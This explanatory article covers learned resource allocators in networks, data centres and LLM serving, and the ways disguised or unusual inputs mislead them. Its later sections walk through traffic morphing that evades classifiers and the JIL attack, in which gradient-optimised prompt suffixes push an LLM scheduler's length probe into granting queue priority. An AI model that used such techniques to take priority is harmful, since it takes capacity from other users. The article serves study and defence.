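# How AI resource allocators are misled by disguised or unusual traffic, and how to guard against it

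## How a learned allocator decides, and who controls what it reads

Resource allocation, in a computer network or a data centre, means dividing a limited supply among users who may together want more than there is. The supply can be bandwidth on a cable, radio spectrum, servers, or time on the chips that run AI models. Engineers have traditionally divided it with fixed formulas, or with optimisation software that computes the best split from a list of demands. Networks and data centres now hand part of this work to learned allocators: systems trained on data that decide how much of a shared resource each user, flow or job receives. (A flow is one stream of traffic between two endpoints, and a job is one piece of computing work.)

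Operators use learned allocators largely to cut costs. *Survey on Machine Learning for Traffic-Driven Service Provisioning in Optical Networks* (Panayiotou, Michalopoulou and Ellinas, 2022) describes how operators have typically sized connections for the worst case and left them in place, which wastes capacity whenever traffic is below the peak. A system that adjusts to demand by the hour or second can serve the same users with less equipment.

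The accuracy of the demand measurements then matters much more. Some measurements come from users who are competing for the resource and gain from errors in their favour. Others are genuine but unlike anything in the allocator's training data. Both kinds can cause misallocation, which is an allocation clearly worse than was achievable with the same resources and the true demand. Someone may get too much or too little, or a share may go to the wrong party.

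### The allocation loop

An allocator repeatedly measures the state of the system, predicts what is coming or classifies what has arrived, decides how to divide resources, and enforces that decision. Telemetry consists of the measurements and reports that a network or data centre collects about its own state.

The steps are easiest to follow in a version without any learning. Kubernetes is open-source software that runs applications on groups of servers. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, a page of its documentation, describes a controller that runs every 15 seconds by default, measures (for instance) average processor use across the copies of an application, and applies one formula:

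new number of copies = current number × (measured value ÷ target value), rounded up

If ten copies are running at 90% processor use and the target is 60%, the controller adds five more. The load spreads over all fifteen, the next measurement is near 60%, and the controller makes no further change.

Engineers wrote several precautions into this rule by hand. The controller ignores deviations of up to 10% from the target. It shrinks the group only to the largest size it computed in the past five minutes, so a brief lull does not remove copies. When a copy sends no measurement, the controller assumes whichever value makes the change smaller. A learned allocator lacks these precautions unless its designers build them around it or training happens to produce them.

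The cycle has one weakness whether or not the allocator is learned. It measures the system under its current allocation, which is not quite the same as measuring demand. For example, a counter on a full link records the traffic that got through, but it can't show how much users would have sent over a link with more capacity.

Four settings recur in the research, and they run the cycle at very different speeds.

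Mobile network operators divide a base station's physical resource blocks, which are small units of frequency and time, among network slices. Each slice is a share of the network's resources reserved for one class of service, often under a service-level agreement (SLA), a contractual promise about capacity, delay or reliability. In O-RAN, an architecture with open interfaces between base stations and their control software, small control programs called xApps can divide the blocks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey, puts their control loops at 10 milliseconds to one second. In *Near-Real-Time Resource Slicing for QoS Optimization in 5G O-RAN*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) built an xApp named xSlice and tested it over the air with ten smartphones. In each round, xSlice queries the base station for the throughput, delay and error rate of every traffic session, then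 decides how many blocks each slice gets. A much simpler xApp in *xDevSM* (2026) only enforces a throughput limit. While a slice exceeds the limit, the program cuts the slice's maximum share of blocks by 5% and measures again. On one of the two base-station software packages tested, throughput settled below the limit once the maximum share reached 35%.

A wide-area network (WAN) connects a company's data centres with each other and with its customers. Its controller decides what fraction of the traffic between two sites takes each path, a task called traffic engineering. At some large providers, it revises those fractions every few minutes. *A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing* (Perry, Frujeri and colleagues, 2023) presents DOTE, a neural network trained to output the fractions directly from recent traffic measurements. On data that included traffic from Microsoft's private WAN,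 DOTE performed nearly as well as a hypothetical controller with perfect knowledge of future demand, and it ran ten to a hundred times faster than a conventional optimiser.

Server autoscaling adjusts the number of virtual machines behind an application. The Kubernetes formula adds machines only after load has risen, so they arrive late if they need several minutes to start. Google Cloud's *Scaling based on predictions* describes a service that learns from up to three weeks of a machine group's own processor load, updates its forecast every few minutes, and starts machines ahead of time. The forecast uses daily and weekly patterns and does not cover one-time events.

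Queues for AI models are the newest case. A large language model (LLM) serves many requests at once, and if it takes them in order of arrival, one long answer can hold up many short ones. Putting short requests first lowers the average wait, but an answer's length is unknown until the model has written it. Dai, Shahout and Sharif (2026), in *Jumping the Line*, study a scheduler called TRAIL that estimates the length. A small learned component, the probe, takes the model's internal representation of the request and assigns a probability to each of several length ranges. It then averages the ranges' typical lengths, weighted by those probabilities. Requests with smaller estimates get higher priority.

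### Three designs

Google's autoscaler and TRAIL both feed a learned forecast into a fixed rule, a design Panayiotou and colleagues call predictive provisioning. This lets an operator log the forecast, compare it with what happened, and trace an error to its source. The rule can also limit the harm from a bad forecast. Google's autoscaler gives current load priority when it exceeds the forecast, so a forecast that is too low causes some minutes of overload while machines start. The effect of a forecast that is too high lasts longer because, according to Google Cloud, the number of machines follows the forecast at first after a sudden dip in load and comes down only as the forecast adjusts.

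The drawback is that a forecaster trained to be close on average can still cause overloaded links. Perry and colleagues give a small example. Sites A and B both send traffic to D, and each can use its own direct link or a detour through C, where the two detours share one link. Every link has capacity 1. Half the time A sends 5/3 and B sends 5/6; the other half, the reverse. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 5/4 for each site, and the best routing for that forecast puts two thirds of each site's traffic on its direct link. The busier site then overloads its direct link by a ninth, because 5/3 × 2/3 is 10/9, even though neither site has cheated. Sending 60% directly would have kept every link within capacity in both cases.

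Reinforcement learning, the training of a decision rule (a policy) by trial and reward rather than from labelled examples, removes the separate forecast. Panayiotou and colleagues speak of prescriptive provisioning here, since the model recommends an action. The reward defines what counts as a good allocation. In xSlice it depends mainly on shortfalls: if a session needs throughput P and gets ρ, its throughput shortfall is

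max((P − ρ) / P, 0)

so a session that needs 10 megabits per second and gets 8 contributes 0.2, and one that gets 12 contributes nothing. Yan and colleagues treat delay and error rate in the same way, let the operator weight the three for each slice, and add a smaller term that favours using fewer blocks, which matters when traffic is light. During operation the policy maps a pattern of measurements to a division of blocks. No intermediate number says "I expect this much traffic", so there is less for a person to check.

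DOTE also maps measurements directly to an allocation, but its designers trained it by gradient descent on past traffic. They considered reinforcement learning an "overkill" for routing because it needs more data and its training is notoriously sensitive. DOTE is as exposed through its inputs as a reinforcement-learning policy is.

A language model can also serve as the solver. *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) examines two such systems. In LMTE, which does traffic engineering, a controller collects data on recent traffic and the state of the network. A trained encoder turns the traffic, the network's layout and its link capacities into an embedding (a list of numbers that summarises them). A language model whose weights stay fixed takes the embedding and a written description of the task, and a light post-processing step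 converts its output into routing fractions. The other system, built on a general optimisation solver called LLMCoSolver, takes a list of jobs, each with a throughput and the number of graphics processors (GPUs) it needs, and selects which to run on a cluster of 200 GPUs.

Such systems can perform very well on average and still do badly on particular traffic. LMTE's accuracy on unseen test traffic was above 99.5%, but Alizadeh and colleagues found a valid traffic pattern on which its regret, the difference between the best achievable performance and its own, was 57.5% of the network's total link capacity. The test traffic came from the same generator as the training traffic, so the high accuracy is little evidence of how LMTE performs on traffic unlike that generator's output.

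The language model can help design an allocator without running in the live loop. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a model helps write the slicing rule offline. The finished rule is ordinary code that a person can read, and it runs about once a second without the model. At the other extreme, agents query monitoring tools and change configurations themselves. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and finds the evidence comparatively strong for reading and diagnosis, but much less complete for agents that act in a closed loop.

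### Who can influence the inputs

All three designs depend on numbers or text that somebody supplies. It helps to sort these inputs by who can change them and how hard that is.

The sender completely controls a request's content and can change it with almost no effort. TRAIL sets a request's initial priority from that content alone. Dai and colleagues chose TRAIL because the user writes the request, which determines the estimated length and therefore the request's place in the queue. They found suffixes of 20 tokens (word fragments) that lowered the predicted length by up to 83.4%. In an ordinary network, the equivalent is whatever a sender can set in its own packets, including their size, timing and labels.

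Load that users actually generate is harder to fake, because someone has to send the traffic or run the work. The measurement is then correct, but it can still be wrong to infer that the load reflects a need or will continue. Large swings in legitimate demand make that inference difficult even without manipulation. On Microsoft's network, Perry and colleagues observed customer-facing demand at more than 100 times its average for extended periods. The sources of variability they name include sudden crowds of users, congestion on links to other providers, and outages that push traffic in through a different site.

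Reports are claims that a device, a user or another organisation makes about itself:

- A base station cannot measure the quality of the channel towards a phone, so the phone estimates it and sends back a channel quality indicator (CQI). The slicing rule in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* reads this figure alongside the network's own measurements.
- For bulk traffic that can wait, some WAN operators install software on the sending machines that declares how much bandwidth the applications want. Customer traffic comes from unmodified apps, so this option is not available there.
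- Users of a computing cluster describe their own jobs. Dai and colleagues cite earlier work by Wu and colleagues on Decima, a learned cluster scheduler, in which a misleading description could sometimes get a job scheduled earlier.
- Agents in network operations read tickets, written procedures and staff notes. Bilal and colleagues class all of these as untrusted, because they may be "stale, incomplete, or maliciously crafted", and want an agent to confirm them against independent evidence before it proposes a change.

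Counters inside the operator's own equipment, such as resource blocks used or data transmitted, are the hardest to falsify, because that takes a fault or a break-in. xSlice takes its throughput, delay and error figures from the base station's side, so users can't simply report false ones. Users can still influence the figures, because the counters record the effects of what they send. For example, an accurate count of urgent traffic can include traffic that isn't really urgent.

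### Adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has shaped to make the allocator decide wrongly. Disguised traffic, meaning traffic or requests altered to look like a different kind, size or priority, is a common form. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data the allocator trained on, whether or not anyone intended it. An input can be one, both or neither. A rush of visitors after a news event, for example, is out-of-distribution but not adversarial. An adversarial input can also resemble the training data. Alizadeh and colleagues restricted part of their search to job lists close to the training data and still found some on which the language model allocated GPUs badly.

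Research has tended to study either ordinary prediction errors or deliberate manipulation, but not both. Dai and colleagues point out that work on scheduling with imperfect predictions assumes ordinary errors and does not consider users who change their inputs on purpose. This matters because ordinary errors fall both above and below the true value and partly cancel, while a user who has found a way to lower an estimate will use it every time. The security literature has the opposite limit. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), excludes failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy.

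The taxonomy also sorts attacks by stage. Poisoning attacks manipulate the training data or the model itself, while evasion attacks give a trained model misleading inputs. Disguised traffic and false reports mostly work by evasion. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Fog Computing Resource Provisioning Through Proactive Hardening* (2026) simulates an attacker who overloads virtual machines by misleading the classifier that assigns jobs to them.

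The stages are harder to separate when an allocator keeps learning. Google's forecaster uses the recent history of the group it scales, and xSlice adjusts its policy while it runs. Load that someone injects can therefore affect later allocations as well as the current one.

### A link with 100 units

A small calculation shows why cheating and real surges are hard to treat separately. A link carries 100 units. Urgent traffic needs 30 and goes first, which leaves 70 for ordinary users. They request 110, including 20 requested by a cheat, and share the 70 in proportion to their requests. Each gets about 64% of what they request, so the cheat gets 12.7 units and the honest ordinary users get 57.3 in total.

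Now the cheat alters its traffic so that a learned classifier labels it urgent. The urgent class grows to 50 units, which the link serves in full. The cheat gets all 20 units it wanted, and honest ordinary users get the remaining 50, down from 57.3. The link is as full as before, and service to the genuine urgent users doesn't change.

A cap on urgent traffic may limit cheating, but it can also deny genuine demand in an emergency. Suppose urgent demand is usually 30 units and the operator sets the cap at 40. If a real emergency raises demand to 60, the cap denies 20 genuine units even though nobody is cheating. The table shows the outcome of each case, assuming that the operator drops urgent traffic above the cap and that users within the urgent class share the cap in proportion.

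| Situation | Genuine urgent traffic | Cheat (wants 20) | Honest ordinary traffic (wants 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest labels, no cap | 30 of 30 | 12.7 | 57.3 |
| Disguise, no cap | 30 of 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Disguise, cap of 40 | 24 of 30 | 16 | 60 |
| Emergency, no cap | 60 of 60 | 7.3 | 32.7 |
| Emergency, cap of 40 | 40 of 60 | 10.9 | 49.1 |

The cap does not work very well even against disguised traffic. It protects ordinary users, but the cheat still gets 16 units, more than the 12.7 it would get with honest labels, and the genuine urgent users lose 6 of their 30 units. Raising the cap to 60 would let through all the traffic in a real emergency, but also all the disguised traffic.

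The operator also can't tell from the volume of urgent traffic which case has occurred. A reading of 50 units could be 30 genuine and 20 false, or it could be an emergency on its way to 60. To tell them apart, the operator needs other information, such as who is sending the traffic or whether anything outside the network explains the rise. An operator who tests a safeguard only against cheats won't know how it behaves in an emergency until one happens.

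## Traffic that imitates a different kind of traffic

An operator can prioritise urgent traffic only if it can recognise that traffic. Encryption now hides the contents of most flows, so the operator can't read a packet to find out whether it belongs to a video call or a file download. It can still measure each packet's size, its direction, and the time since the previous packet.

### From packet sizes to a share of the network

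These measurements differ between kinds of traffic. A voice call sends small packets in both directions at short, regular intervals, while a download sends mostly large packets in one direction. A traffic classifier learns these patterns from labelled examples. For each new flow, it computes a probability for every class and picks the most likely one. Some classifiers also use the raw bytes of the packets, including the headers and the unencrypted parts of the opening handshake.

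Many classifiers decide from the first few packets, because keeping a longer history of every flow on a busy link takes memory and delays the decision. A short history is enough for high accuracy under test conditions. Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026), in *NETGUISE*, tested four classifiers that use at most 30 packets, and all four had an average macro-F1 above 92%. (Macro-F1 combines missed and false identifications into one score per class, then averages the scores, so rare classes count as much as common ones.)

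*SEROA* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the label then affects a 5G network. The classifier runs once, in the operator's core network, on a flow's first packets. The core network looks up the treatment for the predicted class and marks the flow's packets with an identifier for that treatment, which the base station uses to divide its radio resources. The flow keeps its label until it ends, so a wrong guess in the first second can affect an hour of video. An operator could use the same label to choose a queue, a network slice or a tariff.

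### Priority marks that the sender sets

A simpler approach is to let senders declare what they need, and every internet packet has a six-bit header field for this purpose, the differentiated services code point (DSCP). *RFC 2474* (Nichols, 1998), the standard that defined the field, warns of "theft of service", because anyone can write a value that earns better treatment. Enough of this leaves other traffic with no service at all. The standard therefore requires routers at a network's boundary to check the marks on incoming traffic and rewrite inappropriate ones, so that routers further inside can rely on the marks without checking them.

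Many operators erase the marks. In a test for *Barriers in Seamless QoS for Mobile Applications* (2018), a phone sent seven flows with different marks to a server in the United States. Two public 4G operators reset every mark to the default, while a test network and a home Wi-Fi gateway let them all through. One of the two operators also provided the gateway. *RFC 9435*, by Custura, Fairhurst and Secchi, lists seven kinds of rewriting that researchers measured on internet paths between 2017 and 2021. Full erasure was more common at the edge of the network than in its core. Some of the other rewriting is probably unintentional, since routers that still follow an older convention can clear half of the field that holds the mark.

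Cheating is only part of the reason. A mark helps from end to end only if every network on the path agrees on its meaning and wants to honour it. *RFC 9956* (White, Fossati and Geib) adds that when classes are ranked, better service for one flow means worse service for another. Operators then have to restrict access to the higher classes or charge for it, which is difficult across the whole internet.

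A classifier doesn't depend on the sender's declaration. It does depend on the sender's packets, which the sender can also change.

### What a sender can change

Traffic morphing means altering the visible shape of a flow so that it resembles another kind. There are four basic changes, each with its own cost:

- Padding adds meaningless bytes to a packet. It makes packets larger and uses bandwidth.
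- Delay holds a packet back. It widens the gaps between packets and slows the application.
- Splitting spreads the data over smaller packets. Each extra packet needs its own header and more processing.
- Dummy packets carry no data. They can fill gaps or change the balance of directions, and they also use bandwidth.

The sender still has to deliver the data after any of these changes, so the total number of bytes can't fall unless the application itself sends less. A packet also can't leave before the application has produced it. The sender controls only one direction of the traffic, so it needs help from the other end, or from a relay on the far side of the classifier, to disguise the replies.

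### How often imitation succeeds

Wu and colleagues built NetGuise, which disguises traffic using only padding and delay. They first train a stand-in classifier on their own traffic, then train a second model to choose padding and delay for each packet so that the stand-in predicts a chosen target class. For each flow, NetGuise picks an example from the target class that the flow can be made to resemble by adding bytes and time. A final step limits the changes, by default to 30% more bytes and 50% more time over the first 30 packets. NetGuise never queries the classifier it is meant to mislead.

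Wu and colleagues tested NetGuise in two settings. In the first, it has all 30 packets in advance. A live sender would not, so they treat those results as an upper limit. In the second, it must finalize each change before the next packet arrives. The table gives the percentage of flows that classifiers assigned to the chosen target class. The last column is for BAP, an earlier method that applies pre-learned changes regardless of the flow.

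| Traffic | NetGuise, all packets known | NetGuise, packet by packet | BAP, packet by packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video streaming | 85.7 | – | – |
| Mobile apps | 81.8 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| VPN traffic | 82.0 | 33.2 | 15.5 |

The packet-by-packet figures matter more for a live network, and they are much lower. The figure for mobile traffic is 5.6%, not far above the 3.2% that Wu and colleagues measured for random padding and delay over the full 30 packets. Getting a flow into any wrong class is easier, and NetGuise did this packet by packet for 56% of VPN flows and 42% of mobile flows.

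On the VPN traffic, NetGuise added 3.02% to the bytes sent, compared with 19.80% for BAP. But its delays lengthened the opening of the flow by 49.91%, almost the full allowance, compared with 26.71% for BAP. Which method burdens the user less depends on whether they care more about data or waiting.

Wu and colleagues designed NetGuise for people evading censorship, who need blocked traffic to pass as a permitted application. Applying their results to stolen priority is an inference, and a considerably weaker one because the disguise runs in the opposite direction. In the four pairs of classes they analyse on VPN traffic, NetGuise disguises internet calls or tunnel-like traffic as streaming or chat. Call packets averaged 196 bytes and streaming packets 685, so padding makes up most of the difference. Someone who wants the low delay of a voice class has to do the reverse, shrinking packets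 from 685 bytes to 196 and cutting the gaps between them to about a third. Splitting packets and adding dummy ones might achieve this, but NetGuise only uses padding and delay, which can't, so its success rates are weak evidence about whether a download could pass as a call.

The tests of defences are easier to carry over because they concern how much of a flow the classifier uses. The next table covers VPN traffic in the setting where all packets are known.

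| What the classifier uses | Macro-F1 on unaltered traffic (%) | Successful imitation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 packets | 97.2 | 82.4 |
| First 50 packets | 98.8 | 43.6 |
| First 100 packets | 97.7 | 26.1 |
| Direction and timing only | 62.1 | 42.3 |
| Direction only | 41.5 | 2.7 |

Waiting for more packets before classifying a flow worked well and barely reduced accuracy, but NetGuise altered only the first 30 packets in this test. A sender could disguise more packets with more overhead. Ignoring packet sizes removed one way to cheat, but also much of the information that identifies honest traffic. Retraining the classifier on disguised flows helped less than waiting for 100 packets. After four rounds in which both sides retrained, 43.5% of imitations still succeeded.

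Another possible check is the TLS fingerprint, a summary of how a program sets up its encrypted connection. NetGuise leaves the fingerprint unchanged, so a flow could have the packet sizes of a streaming service and the fingerprint of different software. Wu and colleagues mention that a classifier could exploit this mismatch, but they didn't test it.

### What a disguised flow would gain

Studies of traffic morphing usually measure how often the classifier is wrong. Few appear to measure how much bandwidth a disguised flow gains as a result, or how much its delay falls. A high error rate doesn't necessarily mean a large benefit, because a false label gains a flow nothing on an idle link, and on a busy link the benefit depends on the allocation rule.

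The rule in Liu and colleagues' model shows how. Each class has a reference rate R, the throughput for a minimally acceptable experience. It is 50 kilobits per second for interactive low-rate services and 5 megabits per second for high-rate media. The base station divides its transmit power so as to maximise the sum, over all flows, of

log(1 + r / R)

where r is the rate a flow receives. The logarithm makes each extra megabit worth less than the one before.

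Suppose, to simplify, that the base station divides 10 megabits per second directly between two video streams. With correct labels, both have R = 5 and each gets 5. If one passes as an interactive low-rate service with R = 0.05, it gets about 7.5 and the other about 2.5, because the sum is largest when r + R is equal for the two flows. The disguised stream gains because the formula gives more weight to each bit sent to a flow with a small requirement. The same disguise would be a bad idea under a rule that guaranteed every flow its reference rate. Real gains under Liu and colleagues' rule would also depend on each user's radio channel.

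The arithmetic is the same if nobody cheats and the classifier makes the mistake by itself.

### Whether imitation defeats itself

Stolen priority arguably shouldn't be a serious problem, because real-time classes suit small, steady flows that tolerate little padding or delay. A download that really behaves like a voice call moves only as fast as a voice call, so it gains very little from the disguise.

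RFC 9956, which the IETF published in May 2026, tries to make this argument true by design. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, sets internet standards.) It defines a mark for "non-queue-building" traffic, such as voice and game updates, which sends too little to cause queues. Marked packets go into a separate short queue that has no priority and no reserved capacity, so the mark offers protection from other people's queues and nothing more. To qualify, a flow must send no more than about 1% of typical path capacity, and it must send smoothly. In any period T it may send at most

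R × T + one full-size packet

where R is now the flow's maximum permitted rate. On a typical 50-megabit connection that rate is 500 kilobits per second. A one-gigabyte file would take nearly four and a half hours at that rate, against under three minutes at full speed. A sender that marks the file falsely and sends it faster risks overrunning the short queue and losing packets. The network can also measure the rate and discard or re-mark the excess.

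In the IETF thread *Traffic protection as a hard requirement for NQB*, one participant disputed that incentives were enough, objecting that any application able to cope with a short queue could mark its traffic falsely and still seek as much capacity as it could get. The participant wanted protection for the queue, and data rather than thought experiments. White and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that incentives are no defence against malice.

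The argument is weaker for a classifier that labels each flow only once, because the flow has to look like a call only until it is labeled and can then send at any speed. A slower start hardly matters to a download, though it would ruin a phone call. Disguising only the opening also adds little data to a long flow. In one 411-packet flow that Wu and colleagues replayed, NetGuise added 2,520 bytes, less than 4% of the total.

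The argument also holds only if the cheat uses one flow and wants speed. A sender could divide a download among many flows that each look like a call, which is a reason to set limits per customer as well as per flow. If the operator charges less for one class, a user may accept a slow transfer to save money.

Imitation can become self-defeating when many people do it, because padding uses shared capacity. Wu and colleagues sent 20 disguised flows at once through a 50-megabit link. Padding raised demand from 75% of the link's capacity to 93% in one test, with no packet loss, and from 100% to 124% in another, where the link dropped 1.84% of packets. In a shared queue, some of the dropped packets would belong to undisguised flows.

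So the argument holds fairly well where the network keeps checking behaviour and gives the favoured class no extra capacity, but poorly where an early guess determines how the whole flow is treated.

### Honest traffic in the wrong class

Classifiers also mislabel undisguised traffic, and they do so more often as they age. Applications change, new ones appear, and protocols get new versions, but the classifier still reflects the traffic it was trained on.

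Liu and colleagues tested how three published classifiers perform on later traffic, using a public dataset that covers about eleven months. They grouped 89 kinds of application into five service classes. When they shuffled all flows at random before splitting them into training and test data, each classifier scored above 90% macro-F1. When they trained on flows from before 6 May 2021 and tested on later ones, all three scored roughly 75%. Training only the final part of the model, which takes less computation, gave between 20% and 50% on the later flows. The data is five years old, so the drop may be larger or smaller today, but the comparison casts doubt on any accuracy figure from shuffled data. *Respond to Change with Constancy* (2025) found that accuracy also falls between two versions of the same mobile app.

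A protocol update can mislead a classifier even when the application hasn't changed. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Colossus with Feet of Clay*, visited the same 195 websites with two kinds of key exchange, the step in which two computers agree on an encryption key. One was conventional, and the other, which recent browsers have begun to use by default, added protection against future quantum computers. The added protection increases the key data that the browser sends from 32 bytes to 1,216. Three classifiers had learned to recognise the websites from conventional traffic, and on the new kind their accuracy fell from 77% to 19%, from 93% to 63%, and from 100% to 36%. Identifying one website among 195 is harder than choosing among a few service classes, so an operator's classifier might lose less accuracy.

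Training on the new traffic restores the accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained and tested the two classifiers on the new kind of key exchange, their scores were almost the same as the earlier 93% and 100%. But this requires labelled examples, and an operator rarely learns the true class of a live flow. Liu and colleagues propose using measurements of users' experience instead of labels, because if a flow does badly under the treatment for its predicted class, the prediction may have been wrong. This signal is noisy, since a weak radio channel also makes a flow do badly.

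Measures against ageing can also conflict with measures against disguise. Liu and colleagues train their model to rely on features that stay stable over time, including packet length, which is the feature that padding changes most directly. Retraining on disguised flows can also harm honest users. Wu and colleagues warn that a classifier with a stricter boundary around disguised traffic may reject legitimate applications whose packets look similar.

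## Requests that misstate their cost to AI schedulers and routers

A user can also gain by misstating how much work a request needs. The chips that run AI models are expensive, so operators ration them. A scheduler decides which waiting request runs next, and a router decides whether to send it to a cheap model or an expensive one. Both have to estimate the work in advance, often from what the user wrote.

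### Why short jobs go first

Suppose three jobs that need 10, 2 and 1 minutes reach one machine at almost the same moment. The table shows how many minutes each waits before it starts.

| Order | 10-minute job | 2-minute job | 1-minute job | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 0 | 10 | 12 | 7.3 |
| Shortest first | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Shortest first, long job claims 30 seconds | 0 | 11 | 10 | 7.0 |

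The machine does 13 minutes of work in every case. Serving short jobs first lowers the average wait because each job delays everything behind it by its own length. If a 10-minute job is directly ahead of a 2-minute job, swapping them makes the long job wait 2 minutes more and the short one 10 minutes less. When no such swap is left, the average wait is as low as it can be.

In the last row, the owner of the long job lies about its length. That job starts 3 minutes earlier, but the other two wait a combined 20 minutes longer.

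The rule can also tempt otherwise honest people to understate the length of long jobs, because a long job may wait indefinitely if short ones keep arriving, a problem called starvation.

### Misreported jobs in a computing cluster

A scheduler is strategy-proof if no user can benefit from describing a job falsely. *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) checks whether the cluster scheduler Decima is strategy-proof. Each job consists of stages, some of which need the results of others. For each stage, Decima reads figures such as the average duration of its tasks and the number of tasks left. A neural network uses these figures to score every stage that is ready to run, and the highest-scoring stage runs next.

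Testing a few lies can't show that a scheduler is strategy-proof, because some other lie might work. Wu, Barrett and colleagues therefore built a verifier, a program that calculates limits on the network's scores over a range of inputs. It either proves that a property holds throughout the range or looks for a counterexample. It also checks sequences of decisions, since the benefit of a crafted job might appear only several steps later.

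They found that Decima was strategy-proof in many cases but not always, and suggested that its training may need to change. The proofs cover ranges around particular sets of jobs, so they don't rule out gains from lying outside those ranges. A counterexample proves that a user can gain by lying, but not how much time the lie would save on a busy cluster.

A false duration is fairly easy to catch afterwards, because the cluster can record how long the tasks took. A request to a language model doesn't state a duration, so the scheduler has to infer one.

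### Estimating the length of an answer

Each token of an answer requires another pass through the language model, so a long answer takes much more time than a short one. The answer's length is hard to predict from the prompt, since a single line can ask for an essay. *Don't Stop Me Now* (Shahout, Malach and colleagues, 2024) notes that leading systems therefore served requests in order of arrival, and presents TRAIL as an alternative.

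One earlier approach gave the prompt to a small separate model that predicted the length. This was cheap, but it became less accurate when requests varied a lot. Using a larger model for the prediction improved accuracy and took more computing time. TRAIL's probe instead reuses numbers that the answering model computes anyway. In tests with Llama-3-8B, it read the output of layer 11 of 32 and used ten equal length ranges between 0 and 512 tokens. If it gave 80% to the highest range (midpoint 486) and 20% to the second lowest (midpoint 77), the estimate would be

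0.8 × 486 + 0.2 × 77 ≈ 404 tokens

The probe adds about 0.03% to the computation. TRAIL repeats the estimate after every token and blends it with earlier ones, so a single odd reading doesn't change the order of the queue. The average error of these refined estimates was 2.66 times smaller than that of the small separate model. In the 2024 design, the separate model still set the initial order, but the version that Dai and colleagues attacked uses the probe from the start.

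TRAIL can pause a running request when a shorter one arrives, but the half-finished answer still occupies memory on the chip, and the amount grows with every token. TRAIL therefore allows pauses only during the first C × r tokens, where r is the initial estimate and C is a constant set by the operator. *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes this as an age limit for interruptions. With C = 0.5, a request with an estimate of 200 tokens can be paused during its first 100 tokens, and one with an estimate of 20 only during its first 10. A falsely low estimate would help a cheat by getting the request started sooner and by protecting it from pauses sooner.

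On Alpaca, a public set of instructions, Shahout and colleagues measured average completion times 1.66 to 2.01 times lower than with the standard serving system vLLM. The benefit varies with the setting. *Is the GPU Half-Empty or Half-Full?* (2024) tested a variant of TRAIL that knew the true length of every answer in advance. The wait for the first token was about the same as when requests were served in order of arrival, and on some deployments long requests were repeatedly passed over. On such a system, users would have a reason to make long requests look short.

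### Adding text that lowers the estimate

Dai and colleagues named their attack JIL, after their paper's title. The attacker can add the 20-token suffix to their own request but can't alter the model, the probe, the scheduling rule or anyone else's request. While composing the suffix, they have full access to the model and the probe, including the gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the predicted length. Few customers of a commercial service would have this access, though someone could get it for a model with public weights if the operator also published the probe.

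The search starts from 20 exclamation marks. At each of 30 steps, the program uses gradients to find replacement tokens, tries up to 64 of them, and keeps the version with the lowest predicted length. Each request gets its own suffix.

Dai and colleagues tried this on four models. The table shows how much the suffixes lowered the predicted length on average for 200 Alpaca requests and 200 opening messages from the UltraChat conversation dataset. It also shows how often a language-model judge preferred each model's answers to the Alpaca requests over the dataset's reference answers.

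| Model | Cut in prediction, Alpaca | Cut in prediction, UltraChat | Alpaca win rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 83.4% | 25.3% | 84.0% → 23.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.3% | 32.7% | 80.5% → 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.6% | 25.4% | 89.0% → 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% | 6.9% | 93.5% → 63.0% |

The attack was much weaker on conversations. For Qwen on UltraChat it hardly worked at all, since the median cut was 0.6%.

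The answers also got considerably worse. With Llama-3-8B, they stayed about as long as before (448 tokens on average, down from 455) but usually lost to the reference answer. Gentler suffixes, found by stopping the search as soon as the predicted length had fallen by 20 tokens, still produced a win rate of only 10.5%. An ordinary instruction works better for someone who just wants a quick answer. When Dai and colleagues added one asking the model to be brief, complete and useful, the average answer shrank to 315 tokens and the win rate rose to 90.5%.

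A more accurate predictor did not make the attack harder. Dai and colleagues trained the probes in their main tests on the dataset's reference answers, and these probes predicted roughly 280 to 350 tokens too few. For Llama-3-8B on Alpaca, the rank correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.15, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. They then trained a new probe on the lengths of Llama-3-8B's own answers, which raised the correlation to 0.91 on unseen requests. New suffixes still cut the new probe's average prediction from 416 tokens to 48, while the average answer shrank only from 426 to 346.

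An attacker may not need full access to the target model. Suffixes built on Llama-3-8B lowered Mistral-7B's length predictions by 58.8%, compared with 74.8% for suffixes built on Mistral itself. Suffixes built on Mistral lowered Llama's predictions by 25.2%. These tests compared predicted and actual lengths and did not include a live queue.

### How much of the speed-up comes from the queue

For the live test, Dai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on a single chip with five workloads of 25 requests each. They ran each workload with and without suffixes on 5 of the requests, keeping the order and timing of arrivals the same. When at most 16 requests could run at once, the 5 requests finished 1.53 times faster on average with suffixes than without them. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.13 to 1.93, because there were only five workloads.

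The results with 64 slots suggest that queue priority accounts for only part of the speedup. All 25 requests fit into 64 slots at once, so priority should hardly matter, yet the altered requests still finished 1.33 times faster, mainly because they produced shorter answers. Dai and colleagues separated the effects of priority and answer length in further runs with 16 slots, where the full attack gave a speedup of 1.43 rather than 1.53.

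| What changed for the five requests | Speed-up | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix added and prediction lowered | 1.43 | 0.99–1.88 |
| The same, but the queue ran in order of arrival | 1.22 | 0.99–1.44 |
| Suffix added, original prediction kept | 1.18 | 0.93–1.43 |
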